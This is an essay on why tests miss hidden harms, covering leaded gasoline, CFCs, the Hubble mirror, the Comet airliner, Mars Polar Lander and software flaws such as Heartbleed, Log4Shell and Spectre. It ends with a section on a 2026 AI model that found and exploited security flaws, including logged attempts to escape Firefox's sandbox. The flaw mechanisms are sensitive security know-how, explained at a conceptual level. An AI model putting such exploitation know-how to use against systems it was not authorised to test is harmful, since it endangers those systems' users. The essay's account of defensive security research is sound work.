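The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded gasoline on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial lead poisoning, said that a factory might control its lead but nobody could control lead across a whole country. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisoning. Most of his colleagues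 did not know that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl.

Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 134 drove cars on leaded gasoline or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it, 57 did similar work without it, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had used the fuel for about two years. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, and sales resumed in 1926.

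Even if none of the 134 exposed men had been ill, the true poisoning rate could have been as high as about 2% by the rule of three. The committee also examined no children. Its members recognized the limits of a short study. They wrote that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character" in susceptible people, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not, and Ethyl paid for it.

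### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, ran Ethyl's studies and dominated the subject for about forty years. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete about as much as they absorb, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Since most people were well below that level, he thought critics should have to prove that leaded gasoline was dangerous before anyone restricted it. His measurements of how adults absorb and excrete lead were careful, but he had no population without industrial lead for comparison, so he could not tell whether typical levels were natural.

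Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered by accident how widespread lead contamination was. He had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, and lead from the air, dust and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples. He built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories to keep it out. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. He and his colleagues then measured lead in layers of Greenland ice and found a steep rise after 1940, when leaded gasoline use was growing quickly.

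Patterson showed that the exposure was not natural, but he did not show how it affected people. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, studied its effects by collecting the baby teeth of schoolchildren near Boston, since teeth retain lead that a child has absorbed. In 1979 he compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had symptoms of lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and their teachers rated them as more distractible. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there had been no convincing evidence of such an effect until then.

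The study was observational, and critics argued that poverty or differences between parents might explain the gap. Later studies in several countries found the same pattern. *Questioning Lead Standards* (Adler, 2005) describes a combined analysis of seven studies that followed 1,333 children as they grew up. The analysis found harm even below 10 micrograms. American officials accepted up to 60 micrograms in 1970 and lowered the limit to 10 in 1991.

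The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust, and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### The cost in IQ

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 each on average. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost 5.9 on average.

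They started with blood tests of 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys existed for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead and multiplied the number of people in each band by the expected IQ loss for that band, taken from the seven combined studies.

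The people who lost the most were born before the surveys began, so their losses are calculated from estimated exposures. The blood tests also picked up lead from paint, pipes and factories. Some later papers, such as *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, overstate gasoline's share by attributing all 824 million points to it, although gasoline was the main source of lead for most of the period.

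### Whether anyone could have seen the harm coming

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth calls the problems with leaded gasoline "nonobvious" and says that a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal them.

In 1925, Clark, Henderson and Hamilton all already knew that lead accumulates in the body, and reasoned that leaded gasoline would endanger the public. The committee that cleared the fuel named the same danger and asked for research that might have detected the harm. Oversight failed because officials put the burden of proof on the critics and let the seller pay for the evidence.

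Wentworth is right about the limits of short tests. Two years of observing healthy adult men could not have revealed the harm. Henderson and Hamilton expected recognisable lead poisoning and did not predict the most widespread form of harm. No one at the conference suggested that children who seemed well might lose a few points of IQ, a loss too small to notice in any one child. Someone who waited decades for the illnesses Henderson described could have concluded that he was wrong.

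But the test did not need to last for decades. Needleman found his evidence in the teeth of children who were only six or seven years old. IQ tests existed in the 1920s, and although small amounts of lead were harder to measure then, somebody could probably have run a cruder version of his study by the 1940s. It would have required many exposed children, so Wentworth is right that a laboratory could not have done it before the fuel went on sale.

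CFCs fit his argument better. In 1930 nobody knew that chlorine destroys ozone, and no instrument could have detected traces of CFCs in the open air. But Molina and Rowland predicted the harm from laboratory measurements of reaction rates, eleven years before anyone reported the ozone loss over Antarctica, so this warning did not come from trial and error either.

### Two recoveries

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after that prediction and before scientists had published the results of the Antarctic flights. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended production almost everywhere. Negotiations had begun before scientists discovered the hole, and Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery mattered mainly because it persuaded the public and politicians to accept the treaty.

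It was also lucky that industry based its refrigerants on chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone about 50 times as efficiently, atom for atom. With bromine, severe ozone losses might have spread far beyond Antarctica before anyone knew what to measure.

Phasing out leaded gasoline took much longer than phasing out CFCs. The United States first limited lead in gasoline about fifty years after the 1925 conference, and the last country stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars nearly fifty years after that. Scientists in several countries could check the ozone figures with their own instruments, but for decades the main authority on leaded gasoline worked for the company that sold it. CFCs also came from only a few manufacturers, some of which could expect to sell the substitutes.

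The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than blood lead levels. CCl₂F₂ lasts about a century in the air, so scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s. Blood lead falls almost as soon as leaded gasoline is gone. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that 57.8% of children in Shanghai had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in 1997, when the city began to phase out leaded gasoline, and 25.7% did a year later. But the damage to children already exposed is largely permanent.

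## The Hubble mirror, the Comet airliner and Mars Polar Lander

Midgley's tests correctly showed that Freon was safe to breathe, but nobody had tested what it did in the upper atmosphere. Engineers did test the shape of the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror, the strength of the Comet airliner's cabin and the landing sensors of Mars Polar Lander, but all three tests gave misleading results. Each time, the engineers relied on a single result that a rougher but independent check would have contradicted.

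### A mirror polished to the wrong shape

NASA launched Hubble on 24 April 1990. Because the telescope orbits above the blurring of the atmosphere, its pictures should have been about ten times sharper than the best from the ground. But stars came out as smudges with rings around them, and moving or tilting the smaller of the telescope's two mirrors did not help. The main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat away from its centre, so light from different parts of it focused at different points. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990) traced the fault to the instrument that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had used to test the mirror during polishing.

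Opticians shape a mirror by testing it, rubbing away a little glass and testing it again. A spherical mirror is easy to test because light sent out from the centre of the sphere hits every point of the surface at a right angle and returns to where it started. An interferometer combines the returning light with a reference beam to make a pattern of light and dark bands, which are straight if the mirror is perfect. Hubble's mirror was a hyperboloid, a curve that gives sharper images than a sphere, but even a perfect hyperboloid would produce bent bands in this test.

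A null corrector solves this problem. It is a set of lenses or mirrors, placed between the light source and the mirror, that bends the light just enough to make a perfect hyperboloid look like a perfect sphere. The optician then polishes until the bands are straight. But if the null corrector is wrong, the bands will be straight when the mirror has the wrong shape.

Perkin-Elmer's null corrector had two small mirrors and a lens that had to be spaced to within 0.01 millimetres, but the lens was about 1.3 millimetres out of place. The opticians matched Hubble's mirror to the shape set by the faulty corrector to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required. The mirror's error against the correct shape was about 0.4 of a wavelength, nearly thirty times as large.

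The records of how this happened are missing, but investigators reconstructed the likely cause. Technicians set the lens with a metal rod, bouncing a beam of light off the rod's end to position it. A cap with a small hole in it kept the beam centred, and a dull coating stopped the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken off, and the beam apparently reflected from the bare patch instead, 1.3 millimetres from the end of the rod. When the technicians tried to bring the lens up to the rod, the adjusting screws could not move it far enough, so they put spacers under the lens. Investigators repeated the procedure with the original equipment in 1990 and found the mistake easy to make.

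Perkin-Elmer had won the contract partly because engineers could remeasure the spacings in this type of null corrector at any time. That was true of the version for a smaller demonstration mirror, but the larger version needed a longer rod, which did not fit once the instrument was assembled, and nobody checked the spacing again.

### The two instruments that disagreed

Two other instruments at Perkin-Elmer showed the error. The first, the inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and technicians placed it under the main null corrector to align the equipment before each test. The bands should have been straight but were bent every time, and the staff blamed the lens spacing in the inverse null corrector. The second was a simpler null corrector made only of lenses. The staff used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, which the main null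 corrector could not measure because of holes in its own mirrors. The simpler instrument also showed the error, but the staff dismissed it as less accurate.

The investigators found that the lens instrument was accurate to about 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse null corrector to about 0.14. Neither could have certified the mirror to 0.01 of a wavelength, but either could have detected its error of 0.4.

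The two results were also stronger evidence together. Suppose an engineer was 99% sure of the main instrument and thought each of the others had a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong. The probability that only the main instrument was wrong is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.0064, and the probability that only the other two were wrong is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0396. Given that one of these happened, there is about a 14% chance that the mirror was the wrong shape. But two faulty instruments would also have had to show the same kind of error, of about the same size, by coincidence. If the chance of that was one in ten, the probability that the mirror was the wrong shape rises to about 62%. These figures are invented and assume that the instruments' faults were independent, but even an engineer with great confidence in the main instrument had good reason to investigate.

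Some staff in the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned and told the head of measurement and the division manager, but the matter apparently went no further. The scientists who had designed the null correctors worked elsewhere in the company and never saw the results. In Westrum's terms, the division kept its observers on but disputed their observation. It called the main instrument "certified" and the others "uncertified", although it had not defined the words and investigators found no record of certification.

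The project was over budget, late and at risk of cancellation. Perkin-Elmer abandoned the final review of the mirror data to save money, and moved the team to other work. Managers also thought that a test of the assembled telescope would be useful only if it was as accurate as the mirrors, and such a test might have cost as much as the telescope's whole optical assembly. A much rougher test would have revealed this error. So might the instruments at Eastman Kodak, which had made a backup mirror and tested it by different methods. Perkin-Elmer's cheapest option was to take seriously the two measurements it already had.

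The faulty null corrector was still in place in 1990, so investigators could use it to measure exactly how wrong the mirror was. Opticians designed small mirrors to cancel the error, and astronauts installed them in December 1993.

### The Comet's cabin

On 2 May 1952 the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin was pressurised to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside air, about 50% more than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and the airline grounded its Comets. A committee thought fire was the most likely cause but ordered changes to cover what the chairman of the Air Registration Board called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March,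 and another Comet was lost near Naples sixteen days later.

The cause was metal fatigue. Metal can break under a load it could easily hold once if that load is applied and removed many times, because tiny cracks form and grow a little with each cycle. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives. An airliner's cabin goes through one cycle on each flight, as it is pressurised and then depressurised. The stress is greatest around holes such as windows, because the force that the missing metal would have carried has to pass around the edges.

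Regulators required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure, and both the company and the regulators believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. When experts began to doubt this in 1952 and 1953, the company took a 26-foot section of the front cabin that had already been through the high-pressure tests and repeatedly applied the working pressure to it. The section lasted 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. At that time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company expected each to make about 10,000 in its lifetime.

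After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a complete Comet in a tank of water and pumped the pressure in its cabin up and down. That aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split after the equivalent of another 1,830. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives these figures:

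| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | Window corner |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,060 | Window corner |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 | Opening in the roof for a radio aerial |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 | Unknown, since searchers recovered very little wreckage |

The test section lasted about six times as long as the cabin in the tank, 14 times as long as the one lost near Elba and 20 times as long as the one lost near Naples.

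### How the first test spoiled the second

Researchers measured the strain near a window corner of the aircraft in the tank and estimated that the stress at the edge was about 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. At double that pressure the stress should have been 86,000, well above the 65,000 or so at which the metal breaks. De Havilland thought the test section's survival at double the working pressure proved the estimate wrong. The inquiry's explanation was that aluminium can stretch a little before it breaks, so the metal at the corner stretched permanently and the load spread to the metal around it.

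When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal at the corner. Suppose, for simplicity, that the metal yields at 60,000 pounds per square inch and its stress then stops rising. Releasing the double pressure takes away 86,000, which leaves the corner at 26,000 in compression. The working pressure then adds 43,000, so the stress at the corner rises to only 17,000 on each flight, compared with 43,000 in a cabin that had never been overloaded. The overload lowered the stress in later cycles without making the metal itself much stronger. The aircraft in service had never been tested beyond one and a third times their working pressure, which was too little to have this effect.

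The inquiry called this "at any rate a partial explanation". The test section also differed from a real cabin in having fewer windows and a stiff wall across its open end, close to the windows. Cabins built to the same design also vary in how long they last. Experience suggested that the strongest of a batch might last nine times as long as the weakest, so one cabin could last 18,000 cycles and another fail at 2,000. Even 2,000 cycles was more than any Comet had flown, so variation alone does not explain why two of them broke up at about 1,000.

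Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the section's life, but thought 18,000 cycles left ample margin for that. The inquiry found his view reasonable given what engineers knew, and blamed nobody. Unlike Perkin-Elmer, de Havilland had no contradictory measurement to dismiss, but it could have obtained one cheaply by gluing strain gauges, small sensors that register how far metal stretches, around the window corners. The company had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal, not the peak at the edge. The inquiry did not blame de Havilland for using few gauges at the time, but recommended using them widely in future. It also recommended testing two complete cabins, one under a single heavy load and the other under repeated loads. Testing two cabins would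 cost far more than using gauges, but the heavy load could no longer affect the results of the repeated-load test.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced, because he thought it improbable that two cabins would both fail at about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. But he could suggest no other cause, and the wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole by the roof opening. The evidence for the Naples crash was weaker. Hansard (1955), the record of debates in Parliament, reports the minister saying that the court could not give a positive answer about its cause without the wreckage.

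### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999, but nobody heard from it after it began its descent. It was supposed to fall by parachute, unfold its three legs, drop away from the parachute and slow itself with rocket engines. A magnetic sensor in each leg would detect touchdown, and the computer would then switch off the engines.

Tests of the legs had shown that the jolt as they sprang open could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown while the lander was still high above the ground. The software read the sensors a hundred times a second and took two signals in a row as a touchdown. It started reading them early in the descent to keep the computer's workload steady, and was supposed to ignore them until the lander was about 40 metres up. But the programmers had left out an instruction to clear any signal already stored. At 40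 metres, the software would have found the old signal and shut off the engines. The lander, still falling at about 13 metres a second, would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second (roughly 50 miles an hour), nine times its intended landing speed.

Engineers could have caught this in a test of the whole system, in which they unfolded the legs with the sensors and computer connected. But a design error had left the sensors wired incorrectly, so the false signal never reached the software. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test, which would have taken little effort while the lander was still on Earth. Each part did its own job, as the legs unfolded, the sensors detected movement and the software cut the engines when it registered a touchdown. The failure came from how the parts worked together, as it had when the European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.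 Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) also attributes the loss to inadequate software testing.

This is the most probable cause, but nobody has proved it, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, found "compelling evidence" that the engines shut down early. The board also considered six other explanations plausible, including a heat shield pierced by a tiny meteoroid, a collision with the parachute and a landing site that no lander could have survived. If the lander got as far as firing its engines, the software flaw would almost certainly have destroyed it, but there is no record that it got that far. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* therefore overstates the case when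 it says the flaw "almost certainly" caused the loss.

NASA already had a second lander of nearly the same design, and engineers corrected the flaw in it. After several more years of testing, it flew as Phoenix and landed safely on Mars in May 2008.

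## Heartbleed, Log4Shell, Spectre and Meltdown

The flaw in Mars Polar Lander's software would have shown up on the first landing, but a security flaw can remain in millions of computers for years without harming anyone, because only an input that ordinary users never send will trigger it. Browsers and servers exchange messages in standard forms, and programmers mostly test their software on such messages, while attackers look for unexpected ones that trigger a flaw.

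Suppose a server has handled a billion connections without trouble. By the rule of three, the chance that the next ordinary connection will go wrong is probably below 3 in a billion. But an attacker who knows of a flaw chooses the conditions, and may trigger it on every attempt.

### How the flaws worked

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still open, one computer could send another a "heartbeat" message containing some text and a number giving the text's length, and the other computer would send the text back. OpenSSL did not check the number, so if it was too large, the reply also included whatever came next in the computer's memory, such as passwords or encryption keys. Kerner, in *Heartbleed Saga Continues*, quotes the project's own description, "a missing bounds check", which could reveal up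 to 64 kilobytes at a time. Normal programs always gave the right length, so their users saw nothing wrong.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log events. In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look up information stored elsewhere and insert it into a log entry. If an entry contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j followed it, even to a stranger's computer, and could run code that it found there. Programs often log text that strangers type, so an attacker could supply the reference. Log4j's volunteer maintainers reviewed and accepted the feature. A test of whether it could look up information would have passed, because the feature worked as intended.

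Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors. A processor works much faster than the memory that supplies its data, so instead of waiting, it guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays for a while in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Another program can measure how long a piece of data takes to arrive and so tell whether it was already in the cache. From many such measurements, it can reconstruct information that it is not allowed to read. According to Communications of the ACM, Meltdown affects most Intel processors and some ARM designs but apparently no AMD processors.

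The affected processors still calculated everything correctly, so comparing their results with the right answers could not have revealed a problem. According to the security company Flashpoint, Intel told reporters that this was not a "flaw or bug". That is defensible if a chip only has to produce the right answers, but users also expected it to keep one program's data away from another.

People sometimes describe all of these flaws as decades old, but only the processor flaws were:

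| Flaw | Introduced | Made public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | December 2011 | April 2014 | About 2 years |
| Log4Shell | July 2013 | December 2021 | About 8 years |
| Meltdown | 1995, in Intel processors | January 2018 | About 22 years |

Google's researchers said that nearly every Intel processor since 1995 was potentially affected, but they had tested Meltdown only on chips from 2011 onwards. Spectre became public on the same day as Meltdown. It depends on processors guessing which instructions to run next, a technique that chip makers adopted in the same period.

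The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found no confirmed hostile use of Log4Shell before the flaw became public on 9 December 2021, even in classified information (*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, 2022). Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it, some of them from researchers looking for vulnerable systems. Log4j's volunteer maintainers had released a repaired version on 10 December, but the flaw in copies already installed had not changed, so attempts surged because knowledge of the flaw spread. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, because many organisations do not record them.

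### Whether many eyes find all bugs

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, in the phrase "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that if enough people use and develop a program, somebody will run into each problem and somebody else will know how to fix it. This works well for bugs that users run into, but they were unlikely to run into Heartbleed, because almost nobody sends a message with a false length by accident.

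Someone can also find a flaw by reading the code, but wide use does not guarantee that many people read it. Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that a German graduate student, working as an unpaid volunteer, made the mistake in OpenSSL and that a British consultant approved it. Thousands of large companies used the software for free, and none of them reviewed the code after its release. Log4j, which was part of thousands of other software packages, also depended on volunteers. A company that uses free software has little reason to pay for a review that would benefit every other user, and it can easily assume that somebody else has already done one.

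Raymond's phrase leaves out how skilled the readers are and what they know to look for. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about processors fetching data into the cache across security boundaries. More than twenty years passed before researchers turned that warning into a working attack.

### Why separate teams found the same flaw

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. Two days later, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently. They were adding a feature to their testing software to recognise new kinds of flaw, according to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*. OpenSSL had shipped with the bug for two years before these two discoveries, which came about two weeks apart.

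Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google, discovered Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017 and told the chip makers on 1 June. Taipei Times (2018) reports that a team in Graz, Austria, did not know this when it started looking for a similar flaw. The team had noticed how hard other developers were working to add a particular protection to the Linux operating system, and concluded that technology companies must be secretly repairing something much worse than anyone had announced. The Graz researchers found Meltdown themselves, but the repair work had given them a clue.

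The security researcher Anders Fogh's explanation, in cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), compares research on processors to mapping an unexplored world. Researchers start from the same published work, so they face the same frontier and tend to take the same paths into it. In his view, studies of cache timing from around 2005 laid the foundation for Meltdown. More discoveries followed once researchers knew from Spectre and Meltdown where to look. Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) reports that researchers found seven more such attacks that November.

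If Fogh is right, a flaw can stay hidden for years because nobody has the methods to find it, and then become easy for many people to find at once, possibly including attackers who will not report it. Two famous coincidences cannot show how often this happens, because people remember the coincidences and rarely hear about flaws that only one team found. But they are a good reason for anyone who discovers a flaw to assume that others will soon discover it too.

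### Fuzzing, bounties and disclosure

Software developers can find harmful inputs before users do by generating strange inputs automatically and watching for crashes, a method called fuzzing. In 1990 Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that streams of random characters could crash a quarter to a third of the standard utility programs on the versions of Unix they tested. Many large projects now run fuzzers continuously, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for important open-source software.

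Purely random testing is unlikely to find flaws that depend on exact values. If a flaw appears only when one 32-bit number in a message has a particular value, each random message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering it, so a million tests would almost certainly miss it. If two such numbers both need particular values, a machine trying a billion messages a second would need nearly 600 years to try every combination. Someone who reads and understands the code might need only one attempt. Modern fuzzers do much better than chance because they keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and vary them, but they still often miss flaws that need several unlikely conditions at once.

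A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure. A server with the Heartbleed flaw usually did not crash when it sent out too much of its memory, so a fuzzer that detected only crashes would have missed it. Tools such as AddressSanitizer solve this by stopping a program as soon as it reads memory it should not. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined a fuzzer with AddressSanitizer and found Heartbleed within hours, though he already knew the flaw existed.

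Many companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, through programs called bug bounties. This gives people with an attacker's skills a reason to search on the company's behalf. The payments can also attract bad reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations, closed their bounty after receiving many false reports written by AI.

Most researchers who find a flaw follow a convention called coordinated disclosure. They tell the developers privately and publish the details later, usually after 90 days, so that users can install a fix first. Chip makers had seven months to prepare for Spectre and Meltdown. The Log4j volunteers had 15 days between a private report from an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba and the flaw becoming public. They developed the fix in public, as they did all their code. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought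 it plausible that somebody had deduced the flaw from the unfinished fix, but could not verify this.

Publishing a fix does not remove the flaw from software already installed. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell on its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### What AI systems found in 2026

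On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The testers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, guess what might go wrong, and run the program to check. The testers assigned different copies to different files, and had another copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and important.

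One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it, but only by sending a combination of numbers that never occurs in real network traffic. Another was in FFmpeg, software that most large video services use. Real videos divide each frame into a handful of slices, and the flaw appeared only when a frame had tens of thousands. It dated from a 2010 code change that made a mistake from 2003 dangerous. Researchers had written entire papers on how to fuzz software like FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues did not think the FFmpeg flaw was critical, because it would be hard for an attacker to do more than crash the program.

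The searches were cheap compared with years of human review. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen lesser findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The most direct test of whether Mythos was better at finding flaws came when Carlini and colleagues tried it and two earlier Anthropic models on the same programs. Because the programs were the same, they could not account for differences in the results. The programs came from about a thousand projects in the OSS-Fuzz collection, and the researchers graded the worst crash that each model could cause from each of about 7,000 starting points. The two earlier models each caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next, while Mythos caused 595 across those two grades. Mythos also took full control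 of ten programs whose developers had already fixed the known flaws, which neither earlier model did.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the model on its own code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some of the flaws it has described were 15 or 20 years old, and others were in code that people inside and outside the company had fuzzed extensively. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423.

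Mozilla had tried earlier language models for the same job, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The newer systems write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, which removes most false alarms before a person sees them. Mozilla mostly credits better models and better software around them, but does not separate their effects. It rates flaws by the type of crash, without building an attack, so a "high" rating does not prove that anyone could exploit the flaw.

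The model also failed where Mozilla had strengthened the design. Researchers had found several ways to escape the sandbox, which keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer, by tampering with one kind of shared object. Mozilla had locked all these objects instead of repairing each hole separately, and its logs showed many failed attempts by the model to escape this way.

### How many of the findings were real

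Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

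Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check its claims. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic's tests on the OSS-Fuzz projects are evidence that it does, but Anthropic ran them itself.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public record of its findings that September. It listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made him doubt that over 90% had been real. The comparison may be too harsh, since rejecting a report takes less time than fixing a flaw, and 2,096 reports were still pending. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, but his figures are Anthropic's own.

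Garrity's stronger evidence concerns severity. Among findings with both ratings on record, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's developers had rated only 51.3% that way. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. Developers know better than contractors whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws at about the same time.

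### A nearly clean scan of curl

curl was a hard test for any new searcher. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, paid for audits and already used several AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 repairs in under a year. On 6 May 2026 they received a report from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gives the outcome in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he thought that modern AI tools in general were much better than older automatic checkers. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had an advantage over Mythos because they had gone first, when there were more easy bugs to find.

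People kept finding flaws in curl after the scan. Five months later, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's next release would come early because of one "rather significant flaw" and would also fix 21 lesser ones. He does not say how long the flaws had been there, and some may have been newer than the scan. By his account, people had used AI in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months. By November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, their total over nearly thirty years had been 188.

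A clean result from one searcher is therefore weak evidence about what the next one will find, even when both are AI systems. The difference comes partly from better models and partly from people who think of new ways to direct them. Stenberg had seen AI systems report only familiar types of vulnerability, so these results are not evidence that such a search would have found Spectre before anyone knew that processors could leak data in that way.

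Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how another Anthropic scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities that autumn. Curl's developers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg noticed that AI tools tend to find problems "no user ever ran into", and thought these were often less important because some required combinations of options that nobody would use. That is a fair reason to give a flaw a low rating when only the program's owner could trigger it, but attackers could trigger Heartbleed, which no user ever ran into either.

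## Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the Millennium Bridge

Attackers look for the conditions that trigger a flaw, but people can also create them by accident while trying to improve something. A Canadian company built the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine without the safety devices that had hidden a software fault in an earlier model. European engineers reused a guidance system from an earlier rocket in the faster Ariane 5. In London, crowds walked onto the new Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that was steady only when few people were on it.

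### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with electrons for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, which took about 100 times as much beam current as treating a patient with electrons directly. A turntable moved the target and a filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or a set of magnets that spread the beam for electrons. The great danger was that the machine would fire a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

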